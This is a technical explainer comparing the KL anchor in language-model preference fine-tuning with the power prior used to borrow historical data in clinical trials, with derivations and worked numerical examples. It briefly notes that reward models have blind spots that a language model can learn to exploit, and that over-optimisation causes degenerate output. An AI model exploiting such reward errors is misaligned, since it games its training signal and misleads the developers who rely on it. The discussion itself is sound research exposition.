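# How Strongly a Fine-Tuned Model Should Be Anchored to Its Pretrained Reference

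## What a KL anchor and a power prior each do

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people pick when they compare two. Most versions include a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. The coefficient on that penalty, β in most papers, is the anchor strength. Developers have to choose it, and a larger value keeps the new model closer to the reference.

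Statisticians who analyse clinical trials choose a number comparable to the weight on a KL anchor when they reuse data from an earlier trial. They form a power prior by raising the likelihood of the old data to an exponent, a0, between 0 and 1, so that an old patient counts for less than a new one. KL anchors came from reinforcement learning and power priors from Bayesian statistics, so a reader who knows one field well may not know the other field's method.

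### The reference model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y | x), computed one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The people who wrote that text had very mixed aims and abilities, so imitation alone is a poor goal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should have information about the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers about it.

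The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Nathan Lambert, who has written an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), says in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject that a thousand to ten thousand good examples can be enough for a narrow domain, and that about a million prompts make an excellent starting point for RLHF.

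The checkpoint from this stage usually serves as the reference, so the "pretrained" model that later training stays close to has normally had a good deal of training beyond pretraining. Sometimes no suitable checkpoint exists. Rafailov and colleagues had none for a dialogue task, so they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model, Pythia-2.8B, on only the preferred answers to make the answers in their data reasonably probable under the reference.

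### From preference pairs to a reward

Preference fine-tuning uses data made up of preference pairs. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer is that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other is a vague remark that light interacts with the atmosphere and that it is basically just physics. A human or AI annotator picks the first, and the pair goes into the dataset with that label.

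To turn such choices into a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Lambert stresses in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The formula approximates how people judge, and it remains in use in RLHF mainly because it worked early on.

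A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. They then train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and falls towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above it.

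### The penalty for leaving the reference

Training a language model only to score as high as possible on a reward model tends to go badly, because the reward model learned from a certain kind of answer and its scores mean little for answers that are very different. In *Regularization*, Lambert lists what can result when optimisation goes wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematics that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

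Hence the penalty. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, training tries to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x)).

Here π_θ is the model in training, with θ standing for its adjustable weights, and π_ref is the reference. The average E runs over prompts from the dataset and over answers that π_θ itself generates. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

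KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an answer that is e (about 2.7) times more probable under the current model than under the reference has a log-ratio of one nat. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so training code samples answers from the current model, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences.

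Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence, so it is not a true distance. The order used here averages over the new model's own answers, so the penalty is large when the new model often produces something that the reference would almost never produce. The penalty for dropping old behaviour is comparatively small. If a model entirely dropped answers that made up half of the reference's probability mass, and kept the rest in their old proportions, the penalty would be log 2, or 0.69 nats.

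Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since training without it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert finds some form of the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but there are increasingly important exceptions. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes current practice as a small fixed β, or no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models, where a program checks the answer and supplies the reward. Recipes for tool-using agents are dropping the term too. Lambert attributes this to checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than learned ones, so the question of how large β should be now arises mainly in training on learned human preferences.

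### What the penalised optimum looks like

The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) − r/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the log of exp(r/β), and the whole expression becomes the log of π_θ over π_ref · exp(r/β). That denominator does not sum to one across answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs this at the cost of a leftover term, −log Z(x), that does not depend on π_θ. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π_θ and

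π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So π_opt is the optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference's probability for each answer, multiply by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the total is one.

To illustrate the effect of β with invented numbers, suppose the two answers about the sky are the only possible ones. The reference gives the good answer a probability of 0.2 and the vague one 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0.

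- At β = 10 the optimum gives the good answer 0.22, at a cost of about 0.001 nats.
- At β = 1 it gives 0.40, at a cost of 0.11 nats.
- At β = 0.1 it gives 0.9998, at a cost of 1.6 nats.

In the middle case, the reward model scores the good answer higher and training has worked perfectly, but the model still produces the vague answer more often than not because the reference favored it so strongly. Reward and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, the trained model does too, however high the reward.

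### Direct preference optimisation

Getting to that optimum normally takes reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the weights, over and over. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip this with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. They solved the formula for the reward instead of the model:

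r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward part is Z(x), which is expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π_opt gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

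The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable the model makes an answer than the reference does. This log-ratio, multiplied by β, replaces the answer's reward. Training requires no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate any text.

The loss has no visible KL term either, but a smaller β requires more movement from the reference for the same fit to the labels. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the fitted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0), or one half, whatever β is. To raise that probability to 90%, β times the difference between the log-ratios has to reach log 9, about 2.2. Relative to the reference, the preferred answer therefore has to gain 2.2 nats on the rejected one if β = 1, and 22 nats if β = 0.1.

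The loss gradient also weights each pair. The weight is close to one when the implied rewards rank the pair wrong by a wide margin, and it shrinks towards zero as they come to rank it right by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

### Why trialists borrow old patients

Trial statisticians face a different problem, which is having too few patients. They use Bayes' theorem, and the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out its three parts. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses what was known about a quantity, such as the share of patients who respond to a drug, before the study. The likelihood links the possible values of that quantity to the study's data. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior,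 a distribution that expresses what is known after the study.

A prior can be deliberately vague, or it can incorporate the results of earlier studies. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) explains why a trial might use data from past control patients, who received a placebo or the standard treatment. Recruiting a new control arm raises ethical concerns when a disease is life-threatening and has no credible treatment, and it may be impossible when the disease is rare. In 2010, US regulators approved carglumic acid for an enzyme deficiency with fewer than 50 patients worldwide, based on medical charts and a comparison with historical controls. Trials of treatments for more common diseases can also borrow data, including data from treated patients. The FDA's guidance gives the example of REBYOTA, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C.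 difficile* infection. The main analysis of its trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

Old data can also change whether a small difference is statistically significant. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, imagine an animal study in which 4 of 50 exposed animals and none of 50 controls develop a tumour. The difference is not significant by itself (p = 0.12), but it can become significant if the analysis includes a long series of earlier control animals in which the tumour was very rare.

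Earlier patients may differ from new ones in ways that no record captures. Ghadessi and colleagues list several causes: standard care improves, measuring devices become more precise, and better diagnosis moves milder cases into a given disease stage, so patients at that stage look healthier than earlier ones did. Borrowing can raise a trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) or reduce the number of patients it needs when old and new controls agree, but *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that borrowing when they disagree can bias the estimate, increase false positives and reduce power.

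Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that for many standard designs, a trial that strictly caps its false-positive rate gains no statistical power from old data, however it discounts them. To gain power, a trialist has to allow a higher false-positive rate, so the amount of borrowing becomes a judgement about how far to trust the old data.

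### The power prior

Ibrahim and Chen's proposal puts that judgement into one number:

p(θ | D0, a0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 · p0(θ).

In this formula, θ is the quantity of interest, such as a response rate, and no longer the weights of a network. D0 is the old dataset and L(θ | D0) is its likelihood. The initial prior p0(θ), which is usually vague, describes what the analyst assumed before seeing the old data. The discount exponent a0 sets how much weight the old data get. At a0 = 1, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the posterior from the old trial becomes the prior for the new one. At a0 = 0, the old likelihood becomes a constant and only the initial prior is left.

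A value of a0 between 0 and 1 gives each old patient a fractional weight. When observations are independent, the likelihood of a dataset is a product with one factor per observation, so raising the likelihood to the power a0 raises every factor to that power. Gong and Chen (2023), in *Bayesian Models with the Power Prior Using PROC BGLIMM*, use this fact to fit power priors in the statistics package SAS. They stack the old and new data in one table and add a column of weights, with 0.3 for each old row and 1 for each new row, so an old patient counts as three tenths of a new one.

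The most readable summary of a power prior is its effective sample size, the number of observations the discounted old data are worth. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives this as approximately a0 times n0, where n0 is the number of old observations. The usual ceiling of a0 = 1 follows the reasoning in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, an analysis of two cancer trials, that it generally makes no sense for old data to weigh more than data from the current study.

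Effective sample size matters most when the old study is much larger than the new one. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed an AIDS trial of 183 patients that compared the drug AZT with placebo, borrowing from an earlier AZT trial of 823. They gave a0 a distribution instead of fixing it, but the results still depended heavily on its average. When a0 averaged 0.02, the old trial counted as roughly 16 patients, and the estimated treatment coefficient was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. When a0 averaged 0.53, the old trial counted as roughly 436 patients, and the coefficient was −0.36, with an interval that just excluded zero. With the same 183 new patients, only the heavier borrowing supported the conclusion that the drug had an effect.

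### Thirty of a hundred, twenty of forty

A smaller invented example makes the arithmetic visible. In an old trial 30 of 100 patients responded, a rate of 0.30. In the new trial 20 of 40 responded, a rate of 0.50. Ignoring the initial prior, the power prior adds a0 times the old counts to the new ones, and the estimated response rate is

(20 + 30 · a0) / (40 + 100 · a0).

| a0 | Old trial worth | Estimated rate | Standard deviation (approx.) |
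|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 patients | 0.50 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 10 patients | 0.46 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 50 patients | 0.389 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 100 patients | 0.357 | 0.040 |

Leaving out the initial prior barely affects the estimates here. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use a standard vague prior, equivalent to half a responder and half a non-responder, in their example of borrowing from 40 adults for a trial in 40 children. Adding that prior to the counts above changes each estimate by at most about 0.001.

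The estimate is a weighted average of the two trials' rates, and the old trial's weight is its share of the total effective sample. At a0 = 0.1 that share is 10 out of 50, or one fifth. At a0 = 1 it is 100 out of 140, and the old trial dominates only because it was bigger.

The last column shows that full borrowing roughly halves the stated uncertainty. This added precision is a benefit only if the two groups of patients are alike. Otherwise it is misleading, because the estimate is 0.357 with a standard deviation of 0.040, and the rate observed in the new patients is more than three standard deviations away. The fixed exponent doesn't adjust for this gap, so the old trial would have counted as 100 patients whether 12 or 20 of the 40 new patients had responded.

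Both methods need a number that the formula doesn't supply. With the trial data, the estimate can fall anywhere from 0.50 down to 0.357, depending on a0. In the example about the sky, the reference model gives the vague answer four times as often as the other one, and β determines whether the fine-tuned model still gives it most of the time or almost never. The scales differ (a0 stops at 1, while β has no upper limit), and it takes some algebra to settle how closely the two formulas correspond, but whoever chooses either number has to decide how much old information should count when new information disagrees with it.

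## Where the two formulas match and where they differ

The formula for π_opt, the optimum of KL-penalised training, looks like Bayes' theorem, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the match is exact. In their account, the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the posterior is the target of training. On this reading, KL anchors and power priors both weigh a prior against new evidence. But β and a0 adjust the balance differently, so a developer who treats β as a discount on the reference will misjudge the effect of lowering β.

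### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a penalty, where the model that earns the most reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. This collapsed model is the optimum of that objective, so neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent the collapse. With the penalty added, the optimum is π_opt, which spreads probability over many answers, and training brings the model closer to π_opt in KL divergence. Statisticians call this variational inference. When a posterior is too hard to use directly, they choose the distribution closest to it in KL divergence from a family of manageable distributions. Here the family contains every distribution that the network's weights can produce.

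The evidence is unusual because a reward is only a score, whereas a trial has patients who did or didn't respond. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence by supposing that the model is optimal for it and asking how the prior should change given that supposition. Exponentiating the reward is the standard way to turn it into evidence, but they mention an alternative. If a dialogue system must never swear, the evidence term can be 0 for any answer containing a curse and 1 for every other answer. This removes the answers with curses and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

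In this view, choosing a bad target posterior and failing to reach a good one in training are separate mistakes, though they are easy to confuse in practice. Because β helps define the posterior, a better training algorithm can't fix a badly chosen β and only brings the model closer to the wrong posterior.

Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, which include β. It also doesn't explain why expected reward tends to rise during training roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that the formal result probably does not hold when developers limit the divergence implicitly, for instance by stopping training early, instead of using a penalty. In any case, it treats such results about limiting behavior as only suggestive about real training runs.

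### The power prior as a compromise between two posteriors

The power prior needed no Bayesian reinterpretation. What it needed was a reason to discount old data by raising their likelihood to a power, when an analyst could discount them in plenty of other ways. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003), in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*, supplied one. Take two posteriors. One, q_none, uses the new data and ignores the old. The other, q_full, pools the two datasets. For a fixed a0, the power-prior posterior is the distribution g that minimises

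(1 − a0) · KL(g ‖ q_none) + a0 · KL(g ‖ q_full).

The proof uses the same step that produced the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Both divergences contain the average of log g, and their weights add up to one, so the whole expression is the average under g of

log g − (1 − a0) · log q_none − a0 · log q_full.

Up to a constant, that average is the KL divergence from g to the distribution proportional to q_none^(1 − a0) · q_full^a0, so it is smallest when g equals that distribution. The new data's likelihood and the initial prior appear in both posteriors, so each has exponents that add up to one. The old data's likelihood appears only in q_full, so its exponent is a0. The distribution is therefore the power-prior posterior, proportional to L(θ | D) · L(θ | D0)^a0 · p0(θ), where D is the new dataset.

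*The Power Prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a review of the method, calls this result a formal justification. The result justifies the form of the prior but doesn't determine how large a0 should be, because a0 is already in the criterion. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar optimality property for a version in which the data help to set the exponent.

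The result also depends on measuring distance by KL divergence. Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, replace it with a wider family, Amari's α-divergences, which includes KL as a limiting case. Writing z for (1 + α)/2, their prior is

p0(θ) · [(1 − a0) + a0 · L(θ | D0)^z]^(1/z).

As z approaches 0, this prior becomes the ordinary power prior. At z = 1, it is a weighted average of two priors, one that ignores the old data and one that counts them in full.

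The choice matters most when the old data strongly contradict a value that is in fact right. In the earlier trial, 30 of 100 patients responded. This result is about 96 million times more probable if the true response rate is 0.3 than if it is 0.6. A power prior with a0 = 0.5 still favours 0.3 over 0.6 by a factor of about 9,800. An equal average of a flat prior and the full posterior from the old trial favours 0.3 by a factor of only about 10, so a new trial with a response rate near 0.6 could quickly reverse that preference.

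Kimura and Bondell offer their family as protection against outliers and conflicting data. It comes with a complication. Multiplying the old likelihood by a constant leaves an ordinary power prior unchanged, but it shifts the balance inside their square brackets, so an analyst has to settle how to scale the likelihood first. (The factor of 10 assumes a scaling that makes both priors total one.)

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) also tried other divergences, but they kept the target distribution, such as π_opt, fixed and varied the divergence that training uses to approach it. No divergence was best in every case, though Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced alignment and diversity well. Kimura and Bondell's change alters the target itself, so neither result is direct evidence for or against the other.

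### Reference exponent and temperature

Writing both methods as special cases of one objective shows where they differ. The comparison with power priors below is derived from the two formulas and is not based on experiments. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the comparison's central formula for language models.

Entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(y | x)], measures how widely a model spreads its probability over answers. The KL penalty splits into an entropy term and a term for agreement with the reference:

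−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E[log π_ref(y | x)] + β · H(π).

One part of the penalty rewards the model for answers that the reference finds probable, and the other rewards it for variety. β multiplies both, but nothing in the mathematics requires that. With separate coefficients, a and τ, training would

maximise E[r] + a · E[log π_ref] + τ · H(π).

Dividing by τ turns this into a single KL divergence with its sign reversed, plus a constant, and the optimum is

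π ∝ π_ref^(a/τ) · exp(r/τ).

The ordinary KL penalty sets a = τ = β, so the exponent on the reference is β/β = 1 for any β. The power-prior form sets a = a0 and τ = 1, so the exponent on the reference is a0 and the reward enters at a fixed strength.

Suppose the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 2. The table shows how often each optimum produces the higher-reward answer.

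| Value of β or a0 | KL penalty with this β | Power-prior form with this a0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999999 | 0.87 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 0.88 |

The two columns agree when a0 and β are both 1. Below 1 they differ, because halving a0 halves the reference's pull and changes nothing else. At a0 = 0 the reference has no effect, and the reward alone gives the second answer a probability of only 0.88. A KL penalty with β = 0.5 gives that answer a higher probability, even though the reference is still in the formula at full strength.

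The reason can be seen in the log-odds of the preferred answer. The reference margin is the reference's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the other one, here log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The log-odds are a0 × (−1.39) + 2 under the power prior and −1.39 + 2/β under the KL penalty. Lowering a0 to zero removes the reference margin and leaves log-odds of 2, while lowering β towards zero raises the log-odds without limit.

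The KL-penalised optimum can also be written as (π_ref^β · exp(r))^(1/β), up to rescaling. The expression inside the outer brackets is the power-prior form with a0 = β, and the outer exponent then sharpens it. In the example, a0 = 0.5 gives odds of about 3.7 to 1. The outer exponent is 1/0.5 = 2, and squaring the odds gives about 13.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. Lowering β therefore both weakens the reference and sharpens the output.

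The difference is clearest when two answers have the same reward. If the reference makes one four times as probable as the other, KL-penalised training keeps that ratio at 4 to 1 for every β, while a power prior with a0 = 0.5 would reduce it to 2 to 1. A developer who lowers β because the reference has undesirable tendencies will therefore see no improvement among answers that the reward model scores equally.

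### The same operation on trial data

Trial statisticians could copy the KL penalty exactly by counting the old patients in full and raising the likelihood of the new data to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, each new patient would count as two.

With β = 0.5, 30 responders among 100 old patients and 20 among 40 new ones give an estimate of (30 + 40)/(100 + 80), or 0.389. A power prior with a0 = 0.5 gives the same estimate, but its effective sample size is 90 patients, while the β formula's is 180. The β formula therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.036 rather than 0.051. At β = 0.1 the estimate is 0.46, again the same as with a0 = 0.1. The effective sample size is then 500, although the two trials had only 140 patients in total.

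A trial statistician would not accept this sharpening, because it overstates how precisely a single response rate is known, even though it does not change the best estimate. In a language model, the sharpening also changes what users read, because the model samples its answers from the distribution.

### How much the sharpening matters

Slocum and colleagues attribute the sameness of fine-tuned models' output to the KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a judge prefers one to the other. If a share p of judges prefers an answer, exp(r/β) is therefore proportional to p^(1/β). Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. At β = 0.1, the odds become 4^10, about a million to one, so the fine-tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

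With τ = 1, the model would give it 80% of the time. The power prior uses τ = 1 because a new patient counts as exactly one patient. For language models, τ = 1 means that the model gives answers in proportion to people's preferences, apart from the reference's influence. This assumes nobody has rescaled the reward.

Raising β is the obvious remedy and a poor one. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, a higher β also holds the model to the original, which is less well aligned with what people prefer. Separate coefficients avoid the trade. Slocum and colleagues build them into a variant of the DPO loss, which in the notation used here is

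−log σ(τ · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x)) − a · log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

The second logarithm is the reference margin, and setting a = τ = β recovers ordinary DPO.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human preferences, holding a at 0.1 and raising τ from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared the results with ordinary DPO models sampled at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied output, and it flattens the probabilities one token at a time. Separate coefficients gave the better trade-off on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Raising τ eventually lowered output quality, but it never made the text mostly nonsense, whereas raising the temperature did.

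In a second experiment, a related model was trained and then tested on mathematics. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the separated version beat DPO by 10% because it tried more kinds of solution.

The upper end of the range in the first experiment includes τ = 1 with a = 0.1, which is the power-prior form at a0 = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues found that performance peaked somewhere between ordinary DPO and τ = 1, and they suggest noise as one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in that preference dataset, and researchers believe that much of the disagreement is random error. If so, sharpening acts like a majority vote and corrects some of the errors. The extra sharpness from a small β is therefore partly useful, at least when labels are noisy.

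The experiments can't show how the discount exponent performs by itself, because when a is held constant, raising τ lowers both the exponent on the reference and the weight on the reward. A trial statistician adjusting a0 changes the reference exponent while the temperature stays fixed, and none of these runs did that.

### Differences outside the exponents

A developer who set τ = 1 and adjusted only the exponent would still not have a power prior in the statistician's sense. A trial's posterior is a distribution over an unknown quantity that has one true value, such as a response rate, so a narrower posterior is better if it is centred in the right place. A language model's distribution is over answers, and the distribution itself is the product. Korbak and colleagues hold that nobody would want a model that produced only the single best answer, even if the reward were perfect.

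That claim is open to dispute. Someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze has no use for longer ones. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that in translation or summarisation people may care only about the best output. They answer that a full distribution still lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor.

New data also affect the two formulas differently. In a trial with a fixed a0, the old patients matter less as new ones arrive. With a0 = 0.5, the 100 old patients count as 50 of the 90 effective observations when there are 40 new patients, and 50 of 450 when there are 400. Adding preference labels doesn't reduce the reference's influence in this way. Ten times as many labels should bring the reward model's scores closer to the true log-odds, but they don't make those scores ten times larger, so the optimum at a given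 β barely moves. A developer who trusts the reference less after collecting more labels has to lower β by hand.

A reference model also has no equivalent of the count of 50 old patients. Its developers know how much text it was trained on, but very little of that text answered the prompt at hand, and no accepted rule converts the rest into a number of observations. Without that number, some of the most useful results about a0 can't be applied. For example, Reznik (2026) derives an optimal exponent in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, but calculating it requires a historical sample size and a parameter count.

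The upper limits also differ for a reason. The cap on a0 keeps old data from outweighing current data, but the review by Ibrahim and colleagues also covers a case without a cap. In that case, the analyst predicts an outcome for each patient in the current study and treats the predictions as data, in place of results from old patients. The exponent then expresses confidence in the predictions and can be any number from zero upwards. A reference model is more like these predictions than like an old trial, because it gives a probability for every possible answer to the current prompts, so the usual argument for stopping at 1 doesn't apply to it.

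The two formulas also behave differently when β or the exponent is large. As β grows, the KL-penalised optimum approaches the reference, so the second answer's probability in the two-answer example approaches 0.2. A growing exponent on the reference would push that probability below 0.2 and eventually to zero, so the model would give only the answer the reference makes more likely.

The last difference is whether the old or the new evidence is more likely to be wrong. A trial statistician discounts the old data because it may mislead, while the new data comes from direct observations of the population the trial is about. In preference training, the new evidence is a learned score, and Korbak and colleagues list several reasons to distrust it. Reward models have blind spots that a language model can learn to exploit. In two well-known projects, annotators agreed with each other on only 68%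 and 72% of comparisons. Many projects also hire raters from just one or two regions of the world.

β controls how much those errors affect the fine-tuned model. If the reward model scores a bad answer one point too high, the power-prior form inflates that answer's odds by a factor of e, about 2.7, whatever a0 is. With a KL penalty, the factor is exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A developer may therefore want a strong anchor to a mediocre reference because the reward is unreliable, whereas a trial statistician has no comparable reason to borrow from a mediocre historical trial.

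### Training methods closer to a power prior

A brief search found no work that applies power priors to language models directly. The closest was *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adds prior estimates of the reward to a DPO-style objective. It introduces no new hyperparameter, so nothing in it corresponds to choosing a0. Several older training methods are closer to a power prior, although they don't use the name.

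The most literal is also one of the best known. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that follows instructions, the developers kept some of the pretraining text in the mix during reinforcement learning. As Lambert gives it, the added term is

γ · E[log π_θ(x)], averaged over pretraining text x.

This term is the log-likelihood of old data multiplied by a coefficient, which is what a power prior adds to a log-posterior. Here the log-likelihood is averaged over documents. If there are n0 old documents, γ times their average log-likelihood is γ/n0 times their total, so γ/n0 corresponds to a0. The effective sample size, a0 · n0, is therefore γ. Roughly, the pretraining corpus counts as γ documents for each prompt's worth of reward. This is only an analogy, because a unit of reward isn't a unit of log-likelihood, but it provides an effective sample size, which the KL penalty lacks.

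*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the pretraining term was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks. The term did not make the KL penalty redundant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that even with pretraining data in the mix, a KL coefficient of 0 performed poorly, as did a coefficient of 2. The penalty was probably still needed because it acts on the model's own answers to the new prompts, while the pretraining term acts on old text.

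The method needs the old data, which most people who fine-tune a model don't have. *Safe RLHF* (2023) computed the same term on supervised fine-tuning data because the pretraining corpus wasn't available. This arguably imitates a power prior better than using the pretraining corpus would, since the reference model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning.

When the old data are unavailable, their likelihood can sometimes be approximated from the old weights, because the log-likelihood of a large dataset is roughly quadratic near its peak. Kimura and Bondell give the corresponding result for power priors, which in many models are close to a Gaussian distribution centred on the old estimate. The Gaussian's covariance, which describes its spread in each direction, is proportional to 1/a0, so a smaller exponent a0 gives a wider prior.

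The simplest penalty of this kind treats every weight alike. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) uses it in preference training, adding

(k/2) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

to the loss, where θ_ref holds the reference model's weights and k is the strength. This amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on those weights. It is a prior over parameters, as in a trial, but it contains no information about which weights the old data had pinned down and which they had left loose.

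Elastic weight consolidation, a method for learning tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones, does contain such information. It multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of how sharply performance on the old task depends on that weight (taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is also a Gaussian prior, with a separate spread for each weight and no correlations between them.

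Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues went further and built something close to a power prior for neural networks. They fitted a Gaussian, including correlations, to the weights of a pretrained image model, then multiplied its covariance by a factor λ of at least 1 before using it as the prior for a new task. For a Gaussian, multiplying the covariance by λ is the same as raising the density to the power 1/λ, so λ = 10 corresponds to a0 = 0.1. They rescaled the covariance because, as trial statisticians would recognize, more pretraining data keep narrowing the old posterior without making the best weights for the new task equally certain.

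They chose λ by testing a range of values on held-out data. For a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and moved to CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten categories, an intermediate λ gave the best accuracy. Setting λ too low, which relied too heavily on pretraining, hurt accuracy far more than setting it too high, which only made the prior nearly uninformative.

The prior's shape mattered as well as its width. A Gaussian with correlations between weights beat one with the same centre and an equal spread in every direction, and adding the first few correlated directions improved accuracy greatly. This counts against both the plain squared-distance penalty and elastic weight consolidation, which ignore those correlations, at least for moving an image model to a new task. The learned priors helped most when the new task had a moderate amount of data. The differences between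 methods shrank as the data grew, much as borrowing matters less in a large trial.

All of these tests used image classification and segmentation, where the new data come with correct labels. The asymmetry between the two errors may not hold in preference training, where the reward can be wrong and a loose prior gives the model more freedom to exploit it.

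## Choosing a fixed starting strength

Since August 2026, trial statisticians have had a formula for fixing a0 before the new data arrive. Developers have no such formula for β, so they have to train several models at different values. The trial formula is still useful because it shows what the best discount depends on. However, sweeps of β have not found what the formula would lead a developer to expect, which is a wide range of values that work almost as well as the best one.

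### A formula for the discount exponent

Reznik judges an exponent a0 by how well it predicts the new patients. A hypothetical forecaster predicts each new patient's outcome just before it happens, using the discounted old data and the new patients so far. The log-loss of each forecast is the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The excess loss, in nats, is the forecaster's total log-loss minus the total for one who knew the true response rate all along. The best a0 minimizes the expected excess loss.

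Let d be the number of parameters in the model (one, for a single response rate), N0 the number of old observations and N the number of new ones. D is the KL divergence from the old population to the new, per observation. For large samples the excess loss is approximately

(d/2) · log(N / (a0 · N0)) + a0 · N0 · D + a0 · d/2,

plus terms that don't depend on a0. The logarithm is the cost of having to estimate the parameters, and it falls as the analyst borrows more. The middle term is bias: every borrowed observation pulls the prediction towards the wrong population, at a price of D nats. The last term is noise in the old trial. An estimate always fits its own data a little better than the truth does, by d/2 nats on average, and the power prior carries over a fraction a0 of that spurious fit.

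At the minimum the slope is zero, so −d/(2 · a0) + N0 · D + d/2 = 0, and therefore

a0* = d / (2 · N0 · D + d).

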